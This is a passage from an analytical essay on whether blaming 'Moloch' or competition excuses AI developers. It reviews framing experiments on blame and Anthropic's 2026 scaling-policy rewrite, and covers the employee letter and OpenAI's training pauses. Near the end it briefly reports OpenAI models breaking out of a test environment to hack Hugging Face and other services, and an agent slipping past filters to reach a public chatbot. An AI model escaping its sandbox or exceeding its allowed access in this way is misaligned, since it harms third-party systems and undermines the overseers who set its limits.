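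Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto whose work helped make modern AI possible, points instead to people's motives. He told Fortune that short-term profit drives the research "for the owners of the companies", while the researchers are mostly curious about the problem in front of them and don't start by asking what will become of humanity. His account and Tegmark's lead to different predictions about how companies would respond to a law that binds them all. Leaders who want to pause but can't do it alone should welcome the law, while owners who want short-term profit should fight it unless it happens to protect them from new competitors. Anyone can check which they do by reading what the companies tell legislators.

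Replacing "Moloch" with "capitalism" would not by itself be an improvement. "Capitalism" is also an abstract noun, and as Vandenberghe warned, a critic can call almost any such noun a reification. The word also doesn't distinguish firms that compete ruinously from firms that comfortably divide up a market, since both operate under capitalism. Its advantage is that readers told that capitalism, rather than Moloch, drove the race are more likely to ask who owns the companies, what return the owners expect, and who could dismiss a chief executive for slowing down.

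### Condemning the work or the person

Unlike Carrigan, who wanted a better explanation, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller wants more blame for AI developers. In an online discussion in 2025 he argued that people who think AI may kill everyone should be willing to call those who build it evil, and should shame and shun them. He thinks we should morally judge people, not just actions or social forces such as Moloch. Parents denounce anyone who threatens their children, he argued, and if they instead calmly described the threat as the sad result of a game between rational players, they would give the impression that there was no threat. Miller suspects that many people who worry about AI are reluctant to condemn the developers because they are friends, housemates or former classmates. He wants to leave a way back for developers who repent, for instance by telling the public what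 they saw inside the companies.

This is a stronger position than the responsibility objection needs. One can hold Altman and Hassabis responsible for their choices without thinking either of them wicked. One participant in the discussion made a similar distinction. He was willing to call the work evil, and even a company's goal, but thought that calling a person evil usually ends communication, making it harder for that person to change his mind gradually and for groups to negotiate. Miller accepted that his approach would polarise people and said that this was the point. He argued that developers and their critics had been talking politely for a decade, and well-meaning people had joined the companies to steer them from within, yet development had only sped up. He added that the companies pay some employees enough to make them ignore their doubts, and that this makes the wrong an individual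 one.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, was one of the people Miller's campaign was meant to deter, and he replied that he doubted it would work. He said he does his job because he takes the risks of AI seriously, and that he is willing to talk to people who disagree with him. But the discussion had by then turned to Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps, and Barak did not want to deal with people who made that kind of comparison. He thought radicals often delay the success of their own cause, and gave the animal rights group PETA as an example of a campaign that shames people without much effect.

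Barak has an interest in the answer, since he would be among those shunned. But his testimony about how targets will react is worth more than a bystander's, and he did become less willing to talk during the exchange, which supports what he said. His testimony is weaker evidence of how other people would react. Even if stigma doesn't persuade an engineer to resign, it may discourage a student from applying or make a politician less eager to appear with a chief executive. Neither Miller nor Barak offered figures for these effects.

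The best practical argument for blaming the system is that a joint pause needs the signatures of the people Miller wants to denounce. A chief executive can sign an agreement more easily if it describes all the companies as caught in the same race than if it amounts to a confession. Carl, in Ngo's dialogue, also counted it as progress when people stop blaming each other. But somebody also has to notice who breaks the agreement and name them, so negotiators can be vague about guilt only until the rules exist. A company that trains a forbidden model after signing can't use Moloch as an excuse, because the agreement has removed the pressure to race. Blaming the system for the race also doesn't prevent anyone from criticising a particular company, as Tegmark did when he signed a 2026 statement against Anthropic.

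### Whether the candle toppled or she toppled it

The responsibility objection rests on the claim that readers blame people less when a sentence makes something else the agent. The psychologists Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) came close to testing this in *How much for a transitive?*. They gave 236 Stanford University students a story about a Mrs Smith, who accidentally sets fire to a restaurant. In one version she "toppled the candle" and ignited the tablecloth, while in the other "the candle toppled" and the tablecloth ignited. Both versions had the same nouns, verbs and adjectives and the same outcome.

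The students who read that Mrs Smith did these things blamed her more, rating her blame at 4.83 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 4.01 in the other group. They would have made her pay an average of $935 of the $1,500 damage, compared with $689 in the other group. In a second study, with 179 students, Fausey and Boroditsky added the verdict of an independent panel, which had found Mrs Smith slightly, moderately or heavily to blame. The wording still made a difference of $153, but the verdict had a much bigger effect, with students charging her $549 more after a harsh verdict than after a mild one. Readers use good information about blame when they have it, though the grammar still has some effect.

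The third study used an event most of the participants already knew about. During the half-time show at the 2004 Super Bowl, the singer Justin Timberlake pulled away part of Janet Jackson's costume and exposed her breast on national television. Fausey and Boroditsky asked 589 people online to divide the blame between Timberlake, Jackson and chance. People who read that he "tore part of the bodice" gave Timberlake 39 per cent of the blame, while those who read that "part of the bodice tore" gave him 30 per cent. The share given to chance rose from 34 to 43 per cent. The wording had the same effect on people who also watched a video of the incident.

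The missing blame went to chance, which nobody can fine or question, rather than to Jackson, the other person involved. This is the most useful detail for judging talk of Moloch. If a sentence about competition works the same way, the blame it takes off one executive will disappear rather than move to his shareholders or to the officials who failed to regulate him.

The basic finding has held up well in English. In *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022) repeated the first two studies with a large sample of Americans, using a method they fixed in advance, and got the same results. With Croatian students, they found a smaller effect on blame in the first study and no effect on the proposed payment in either study. Sudo, Durant and colleagues (2019) also reported, in the conference poster *'he Ignited the Napkin'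 Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'*, that the wording affected both blame and liability among American undergraduates.

Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell which comes first, the wording or the judgement. Fausey and Boroditsky searched the records of London's Old Bailey from 1674 to 1913. The court convicted in 77 per cent of cases where the record contained "burned it", and in 57 per cent where it contained "it burned". They point out that witnesses may have been more likely to say "he burned it" about defendants who had done so. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* supports this suspicion. People watched an event and then described it, and those who thought the outcome was intentional were more likely to choose verbs with a person as the subject. In *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, Zhou, Smith and Lee studied more than 22,000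 accounts of quarrels that people had posted online for strangers to judge. They found that how often the writers presented themselves as acting, or as acted upon, differed with the verdict they received.

Tegmark may speak of Moloch because he already thinks the leaders deserve little blame, and his listeners may learn his opinion from his choice of words. Fausey and Boroditsky acknowledge that wording can convey this kind of information. Listeners who then blame the leaders less aren't necessarily making a mistake. They are trusting a man who has talked to the leaders, and whether they should depends on how well he judged those conversations.

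The stories also differ from Tegmark's sentence in their grammar. "The candle toppled" leaves out Mrs Smith and names no other agent. The equivalent for AI would be "development continued", which a newspaper could print without being accused of mythology. "Moloch is forcing them to go faster" mentions the leaders but adds a culprit. Adding Moloch might draw more blame away from the leaders than leaving them out would. It might also draw away less, because readers know that no such god exists and the leaders are still in the sentence. Mrs Smith also had an accident, whereas companies train large AI models deliberately.

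### A market that climbs

The goals objection predicts a different harm, that people who describe something as an agent will forecast its behaviour badly. Morris, Sheldon and colleagues (2006) examined this in *Metaphors and the market*, using the Nasdaq, an American share index. Students saw the index's prices from six days, three when it rose and three when it fell, and a television commentator's remark. For some students, the commentator described the index as acting ("the Nasdaq climbed higher"). For others, he either described it as an object moved by outside forces ("the Nasdaq was pushed higher") or used no metaphor. The students then forecast the next day's closing price on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no change.

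Morris and colleagues subtracted each student's average forecast after falling days from the average after rising days. A large difference means the student expected the market to keep moving in the same direction. Among students who saw the prices as a graph, the difference was 1.51 when the market was described as acting, 0.55 when it was described as being pushed, and 0.42 with no metaphor. Economists generally hold that one day's movement doesn't predict the next day's, so the students who read about an acting market made the least reliable forecasts. When the prices came in a table, the differences were 1.05, 0.75 and 0.93, and the wording had no clear effect.

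It is less certain why the wording mattered. Morris and colleagues think the verb leads readers to picture something with an inner drive, which will presumably still be there tomorrow. But readers may also take "climbed" as a sign that the commentator believes the rise will last. The wording most affected what students thought the commentator expected, and this accounted for most of the effect on their own forecasts. Morris and colleagues answer that readers who were only taking a hint would do so as readily from a table as from a graph. But the difference between graphs and tables was too small to be statistically reliable for the students' own forecasts. The report also gives the number of students as 64, while its statistical tests imply 108.

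If the Moloch metaphor affects listeners as describing the Nasdaq as "climbing" did, "Moloch is forcing them to go faster" will make them expect the companies to keep getting faster. That would work against Tegmark, who wanted people to believe that a pause was possible. The listeners might still be right, because new investment can keep an industry speeding up, while a share index has no similar force sustaining its rise from one day to the next. The metaphor may also have the opposite effect on people who, like kylescot, are roused by an enemy.

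Moloch also doesn't fit the way commentators usually describe markets as agents. Morris and colleagues collected 1,454 descriptions of share indices from an American business programme in the first half of 2000. In 569, the index was described as acting, as in "the Nasdaq climbed", and in 433 it was described as an object. The more an index had gained, the more often commentators described it as acting, and after losses they more often described it as a falling object. Morris and colleagues found the same pattern in a period of falling prices and in a laboratory experiment. They suggest that people associate upward movement with living things, because animals can climb but stones only fall. Moloch is a name for things getting worse, so this habit probably doesn't explain the metaphor's appeal.

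### Crime as a beast

A wild beast resembles Moloch more than a share index does, because it has an appetite. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) asked 485 students to read a short report about rising crime in an invented city called Addison and propose a solution. One version described crime as a wild beast that preyed on the city and lurked in its neighbourhoods, and the other described it as a virus that infected the city and plagued its neighbourhoods. Both versions used the same statistics. Among students who read about the beast, 74 per cent proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56 per cent of those who read about the virus. The rest proposed reforms, such as better schools or less poverty. Only 3 per cent of the students said the metaphor had influenced them, and most pointed to the statistics.

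In a second experiment, with 253 people online, the two reports differed by a single word, and the figures were 71 per cent for "beast" and 54 per cent for "virus". The words had no effect when people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report containing neither word. In the next two experiments, participants chose what to investigate before advising the city. When the metaphor was in the first sentence, 40 per cent of those who read "beast" chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22 per cent of those who read "virus". The metaphor made no difference when it was in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that a metaphor works by shaping how people understand what they read after it.

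Taken at face value, the results count against a simple version of the responsibility objection, because the beast metaphor made readers keener to catch and punish people. But the beast stood for criminals, whereas Moloch stands for the pressure that rivals put on each other, so this effect may not carry over. The metaphor might still influence the kind of remedy people prefer. People hunt a beast, but they look for the source of a virus and try to stop it spreading. Tegmark wanted common safety standards, which belong with the reforms, so he might have done better to compare the race to an epidemic.

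Even this much is in doubt, because other researchers couldn't find the effect. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) pointed out that the earlier experiments had no neutral version, so nobody could tell whether the beast metaphor, the virus metaphor or both had influenced people. They added a report that called crime a "problem". They also wrote versions without the many suggestive phrases in the rest of the text, such as "defense systems have weakened". Participants ranked five measures against crime after reading, and in the first two experiments they also ranked them beforehand.

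In four experiments, one Dutch and three American, the metaphor made no detectable difference, with or without the suggestive phrases. The first three had about 250 participants each and could easily have missed a small effect. The fourth had 1,026, enough for a good chance of detecting one. In that experiment, 53 per cent of those who read about crime as a beast put an enforcement measure first, compared with 55 per cent of those who read about it as a virus and 56 per cent of those who read about it as a problem. In both experiments that measured opinions beforehand, reading the report made people favour enforcement more, whichever word it used.

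Some evidence does suggest that metaphors influence reasoning. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* reports an effect even among people who could no longer remember which metaphor they had read. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, the original researchers repeated their studies and found the effect again, while stressing that public opinion about crime had been shifting. But the effect comes and goes with the period, the question and the position of a sentence, so it is a poor basis for confident claims about how a single word affects the public. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), who reviewed the research on framing, write that people are understandably drawn to "fantastical stories about the manipulative powers of language". Critics and admirers of the Moloch metaphor are both susceptible to such stories, since both assume that the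 name is powerful.

### How to test the name itself

None of these experiments used the word Moloch or a sentence in which an outside force compels people to act. Researchers could test such wording directly and cheaply by giving readers the same short account of the spring of 2023 with one of four endings: the executives chose to continue, development continued, competition forced the executives to continue, or Moloch forced them to continue. Readers would then say how much they blamed the executives, whether they expected the companies to slow down, and what they thought governments should do.

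If the last two endings reduced blame by the same amount, the excuse would come from the word "forced", and replacing Moloch with "competition" or "capitalism" wouldn't remove it. If only the Moloch ending reduced blame, that would support Carrigan's complaint about the name. If the Moloch ending didn't change blame but increased readers' support for a law, Tegmark would have a good reason to keep using the name. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect half as large as the one on Mrs Smith's blame, the experiment would need roughly 225 readers for each ending, or 900 in all, fewer than Steen and colleagues recruited for their last experiment.

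## Anthropic's 2026 change to its safety policy: competitive pressure and a company's choice

In September 2023, the month in which Tegmark told The Guardian that no company could pause alone, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, promised to do so if necessary. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) committed it to stop developing more capable models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise, saying that less careful rivals might overtake it. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic has published both versions of the policy, and the employee who led the rewrite has defended it at length, so readers can compare what rivals imposed on the company with what its leaders decided.

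### A promise made with rivals in mind

Anthropic modelled its 2023 policy on the safety levels of biological laboratories. It placed the Claude of that time at level 2, which covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were not yet likely to cause a catastrophe. A level 3 model might substantially help someone build a biological weapon, for example. Before training one, Anthropic would need security that criminals were unlikely to break.

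Anthropic designed its tests to trigger a warning when a model had used about a sixth of the effective computing power of a dangerous one, and it planned to repeat them each time that computing power increased fourfold. A model that narrowly avoided a warning could therefore reach at most two thirds of the dangerous amount before the next test. If a warning came before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training.

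In a footnote, Anthropic said it would ignore other companies' models when judging the danger of its own, to avoid a "race to the bottom". If a rival's model posed a catastrophic risk, that did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. It allowed itself to loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's later description of the policy, said the company was adopting these rules "unilaterally" and called the pause perhaps their most notable part.

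*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how the exception soon grew in later versions. From the second version, published in 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would have to press the American government to act. This exception was in a footnote, while the front of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. People who read only the front page had good reason to think the promise was firmer than it was.

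### What replaced the promise

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing level 3 protections. But protecting its most powerful models from state-backed thieves, for instance, is now a recommendation to the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Instead of the pause, the company promises a public report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of safety goals against which it will grade itself.

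Anthropic would still delay a model in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead, meaning that it has developed or will soon develop a "highly capable" model and no competitor will have one soon. A highly capable model is one that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in a single year. Anthropic would then wait until it could make a strong case that it had contained the catastrophic risk, but only for as long as it believed its lead was significant. For example, if the safeguards would take nine months to build and the nearest rival were six months behind, Anthropic would wait at most six months and could then proceed without the safeguards.

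Anthropic would also delay its own model if it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, could show that it had contained the risk. The delay would last until Anthropic matched them. A single careless competitor would release Anthropic from this commitment. If four competitors each had an independent 80 per cent chance of providing the evidence, the chance that all four would do so is 41 per cent. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

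Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic therefore has an established way of turning its leaders' views into a decision, which makes a company a group agent on List and Pettit's account. Saying "competition weakened the policy" leaves out the company and the directors who had to approve the change.

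### If the careful company stops

Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one company paused to improve its safeguards while others trained and sold models without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to influence the others. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem.

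It then concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for. When Anthropic withdrew the promise, it was therefore acting on a forecast of competitive pressure, as it had not yet faced having to pause while rivals rushed ahead.

The forecast may be right, but whether a pause would make the world less safe depends on quantities that Anthropic doesn't estimate in the policy. Suppose the other companies' models carry a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe if Anthropic stops. If it continues, its own models add 2 percentage points, but its research and advice reduce the risk from the others by 3 points. The total is 9 per cent, so continuing is safer. If the research and advice reduce the risk by only 1 point, the total is 11 per cent, and Anthropic should stop. Any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can use the same argument, and if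 they all do, none will stop.

Under the 2023 plan, Anthropic would have kept selling its existing models during a pause and spent the time on safeguards. It would hardly have lost its ability to do safety research in a month, though it might have in three years. The argument against pausing is therefore much stronger for a long pause than for a short one, and a company could promise a pause of limited length.

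Anthropic has at least promised to explain its reasoning. If it decides to go ahead with a dangerous model partly because rivals' models are also dangerous, it must explain in its risk report how it compares with those rivals, what good comes of its going ahead, and what it has done to bring about regulation. The board and the trust must then approve the report.

### The reasons of the man who led the rewrite

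According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky led the work on the new policy. Karnofsky had helped devise policies of this kind in 2023, and he defended the change in a long blog post. He justifies it mainly by what he sees as the old policy's bad design, rather than by competition, and says he had been pressing for a new policy since February 2025.

Karnofsky thought one flaw was that the policy required safeguards nobody could build in time. Anthropic's leaders thought that models that needed protection against state-backed thieves might well arrive within two years. He saw no way to have that protection ready without stopping development, perhaps for years, or putting so much into security that the effect would be similar. Staff had worked hard towards level 3, which was difficult but possible. The next level seemed so remote that they had little idea how to prepare for it.

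The policy also put pressure on the people who judged the risks. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop work, so everyone involved had a reason to find that the model had not. Karnofsky doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions, but he says he felt the pressure. The judgements were also getting harder. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". The new policy took effect two weeks later.

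Anthropic gave up the promise just as it was beginning to matter, which is a reason for suspicion. Karnofsky had campaigned for the change for a year, so it was not a sudden reaction to one model. But he wanted the change partly because he could see what Anthropic would soon have to sacrifice to keep the promise, so some suspicion remains.

His last reason is that a company may be unable to show that a model is safe long before it can convince anyone else that the model is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its level 3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable research, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that stopped work during such a period would look deluded, encourage its rivals and make later warnings less credible. He accepts that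 pausing alone might be right in some circumstances, but doesn't trust anyone to define them in advance.

These reasons depend on competition to different degrees. A company without rivals would still lose money by stopping, so its staff would also be tempted to understate risks. Rivals are the reason that stopping for years would be so expensive and that somebody else would probably build the dangerous model in the meantime. Anyone who says Anthropic changed its policy because of competition is naming one of several reasons, and the main defender of the change puts a different one first.

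Karnofsky also disagrees with the company's description of the problem. He denies that the present race is a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat another's pause as an opportunity. But the same is true of the bakers, each of whom gains most when she opens and her rival stays closed. The two situations would differ if those companies would also refuse a pause that bound everybody. In that case, Anthropic is facing rivals who don't want to escape the race, and only a government could stop them. Otherwise, an agreement is possible, and a company's public promises could help bring it about.

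### The excuse it gives to others

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to approve of it on balance. They value the new reports, which also cover unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally. But they think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Publishing a report that admits to high risk and gives reasons for going ahead attracts much less attention from the public, and perhaps from regulators, than breaking a promise to pause. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and evaluates its own work. In April the company partly addressed this complaint by giving its trust the power to request outside reviews of the reports and to approve the reviewers.

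Eleven companies had followed Anthropic in adopting safety policies, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. Williams and Freund fear that some will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their promises without offering new reports in exchange. A director who wants to keep a promise to pause now has to explain why her company should be stricter than one known for its caution. Anthropic changed its policy because of what other companies might do, and the change added to the pressure on them.

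They also argue that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it had. Karnofsky thought sufficient regulation was unlikely in the political climate of the time. That is a reason to expect the campaign to fail, but Anthropic has more influence over its chances than most, and a company that says only a common rule can make the industry safe has little excuse for not pushing hard for one.

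Williams and Freund think it is better to be honest than to keep a promise on paper that the company won't follow in practice. I find this convincing as advice to the public, who are better off knowing what to expect, but less convincing as a defence of the board. An outsider can predict that Anthropic would not have paused, but the directors would have made that decision themselves, so they can't treat their own future conduct as a fact about the world that they must adapt to.

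### Employees ask for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signers. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by which time it had 1,224 signatures. The signers think AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They write that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on their own. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

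This explanation is more useful than the name Moloch would have been, because the signers identify what is missing, a way to check whether a laboratory in another company or country has really slowed down. If that is the obstacle, research on methods of checking should help, and people can find out whether it does. The statement therefore partly answers the cause objection.

It is weaker on responsibility. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei signed, and so did Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Much of the pressure on each company comes from the other, so some of the people who complained of the pressure were also applying it. Leo Gao of OpenAI was more exact in his own comment, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which leaves open the possibility that one could.

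Signing also required little sacrifice, because preparing tools is a small burden for a company. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. On the day it appeared, about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, by one count, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its laboratory DeepMind. These figures suggest that concern is widespread among people who know the technology, but they don't show how many would accept a rule that delayed their own company's next model.

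Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought the statement far too soft. If engineers disagreed about a bridge as experts disagree about AI, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would be impressed by a joint statement that opened with how much the bridge could improve commuting. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but defended the wording, because people who disagree about the size of the danger could all sign. He also thought the companies were investing far less in safety than their own interests justified, and that they would benefit from moving staff to that work even if it slowed them a little. If he is right, competition doesn't prevent companies from making that move, and those that don't make it are mistaken about their own interests.

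### OpenAI stops twice

The claim that no laboratory can slow down alone was tested within three weeks. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI gave two reasons. One was a hack in July, when its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The other was early evidence that a coming model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy.

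OpenAI said the new security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that its new monitoring required about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. It did not mention waiting for a rival to do the same.

A second pause followed in September. On the 20th, an AI agent in training was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filters and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the repair. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

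OpenAI, a leading company, stopped important work twice in one summer and autumn without an agreement, so the claim that "no company can pause alone" is false if it means any pause at all. But the two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, roughly a seventh of the six months that the 2023 letter had asked for, and neither stopped all work. Karnofsky had predicted that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a safety policy. OpenAI's pauses come close to contradicting him, though he could reply that two weeks is not significant and that the incidents mattered more than the policy.

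The pauses are also weak evidence that a company will make sacrifices for everyone else's safety, because they may have been good business. Suppose that a two-week delay costs a company $200 million, and that continuing brings a 10 per cent chance of another break-in. If a break-in would cost the company $3 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, the expected loss from continuing is $300 million, and the company should stop even if its rivals don't. If the company would bear only $1 billion of the damage, the expected loss is $100 million, and it gains by continuing, however much the break-in would harm other people. A pause after an incident shows that a company can afford to stop, but we would need a case in which most of the danger fell on other people to learn whether it would stop for their sake.

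That calculation also suggests a remedy missing from Anthropic's argument. If a court or a legislature made companies pay for more of the harm they cause, it would more often be worthwhile for a company to pause without its rivals' consent.

### Calls for a law

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that by late September the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. President Trump had just agreed with President Xi to share information about the dangers of AI, but he told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China. The company leaders said they could not slow down alone, but the head of the government they were asking for help opposed a slowdown, also for a competitive reason.

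When Amodei proposed ways to pace AI development that autumn, critics called the proposals "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. A rule can fit that description and still be worth having, so it helps to ask how each rule would affect the company proposing it. Expensive paperwork is harder for a new company to bear than for a large one, while a compulsory wait before training a stronger model most burdens whichever company is ahead. If a leading company argues for a rule like the compulsory wait and accepts it when it applies, that is better evidence of good faith than signing a general statement.

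Other critics blamed the company directly. In November 2026 Tegmark and others signed a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Read literally, this is a judgement by an absolute standard, the kind Anthropic set for itself in 2023 when it refused to count other companies' dangerous models in its own favour. Anthropic could answer, perhaps correctly, that it is safer than its rivals, but that answer would not have been enough under its original policy.

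### Would another board have done the same?

The substitution test asks whether a different person or company in the same position would have produced the same outcome. It gives two answers here because there are two outcomes to explain. One is that Anthropic does not take a several-year pause while others carry on. Most boards would probably have made the same choice, since a company that stopped for that long might not survive as a leading developer. Competition explains this outcome fairly well, provided we remember that Anthropic chose to compete at the front in the first place.

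The other outcome is that Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026 and replaced it with these particular commitments. The people involved mattered more to this outcome. Karnofsky pressed for the change for a year and accepts much of the responsibility for it. He considered drafting the new policy and keeping it in reserve until Anthropic needed to use its exception. He decided against this but doesn't think it would have been obviously wrong, and a board advised by somebody else might well have chosen it. Williams and Freund compare three courses that were open to Anthropic and suggest some additions to the one it chose. The last option in the table is the conditional promise, which would also have tested what company leaders told Tegmark in 2023.

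| Option in February 2026 | Cost to Anthropic | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise and stop if necessary | Possibly years of lost progress | Less careful rivals take the lead |
| Keep the promise and use the exception when it applies | Little at first | Staff still have a reason to understate dangers |
| Replace the promise with reports and goals, as Anthropic did | Loss of trust | Other companies weaken their promises |
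| Do the same, but also guarantee staff or money for the goals and require the board to approve powerful models | Some money and flexibility | The guarantees turn out to be badly chosen |
| Promise to pause once named rivals have made the same promise | Legal advice, and nothing more until all have signed | A rival refuses |

Only the first option would have required Anthropic to fall behind. Competition is therefore a strong reason against that option, but it does little to explain why Anthropic preferred the third to the fourth. Williams and Freund think the additional guarantees would have demanded fairly little of Anthropic.

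The conditional promise differs from Anthropic's existing commitment to match its competitors once they can all show that they have contained the risk. If two companies both adopt that commitment, each can wait for the other to become safe first, and neither ever has to act. A promise that takes effect when the rival signs the same promise avoids this, because once both have signed, both must pause. The companies would need a way to check that each had really stopped, which the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" want governments to help develop. They would also need to take care with competition law, a difficulty that one of the signers from OpenAI raised. Anthropic's policy doesn't rule out such a promise, and in April 2026 the company added a sentence to make clear that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.
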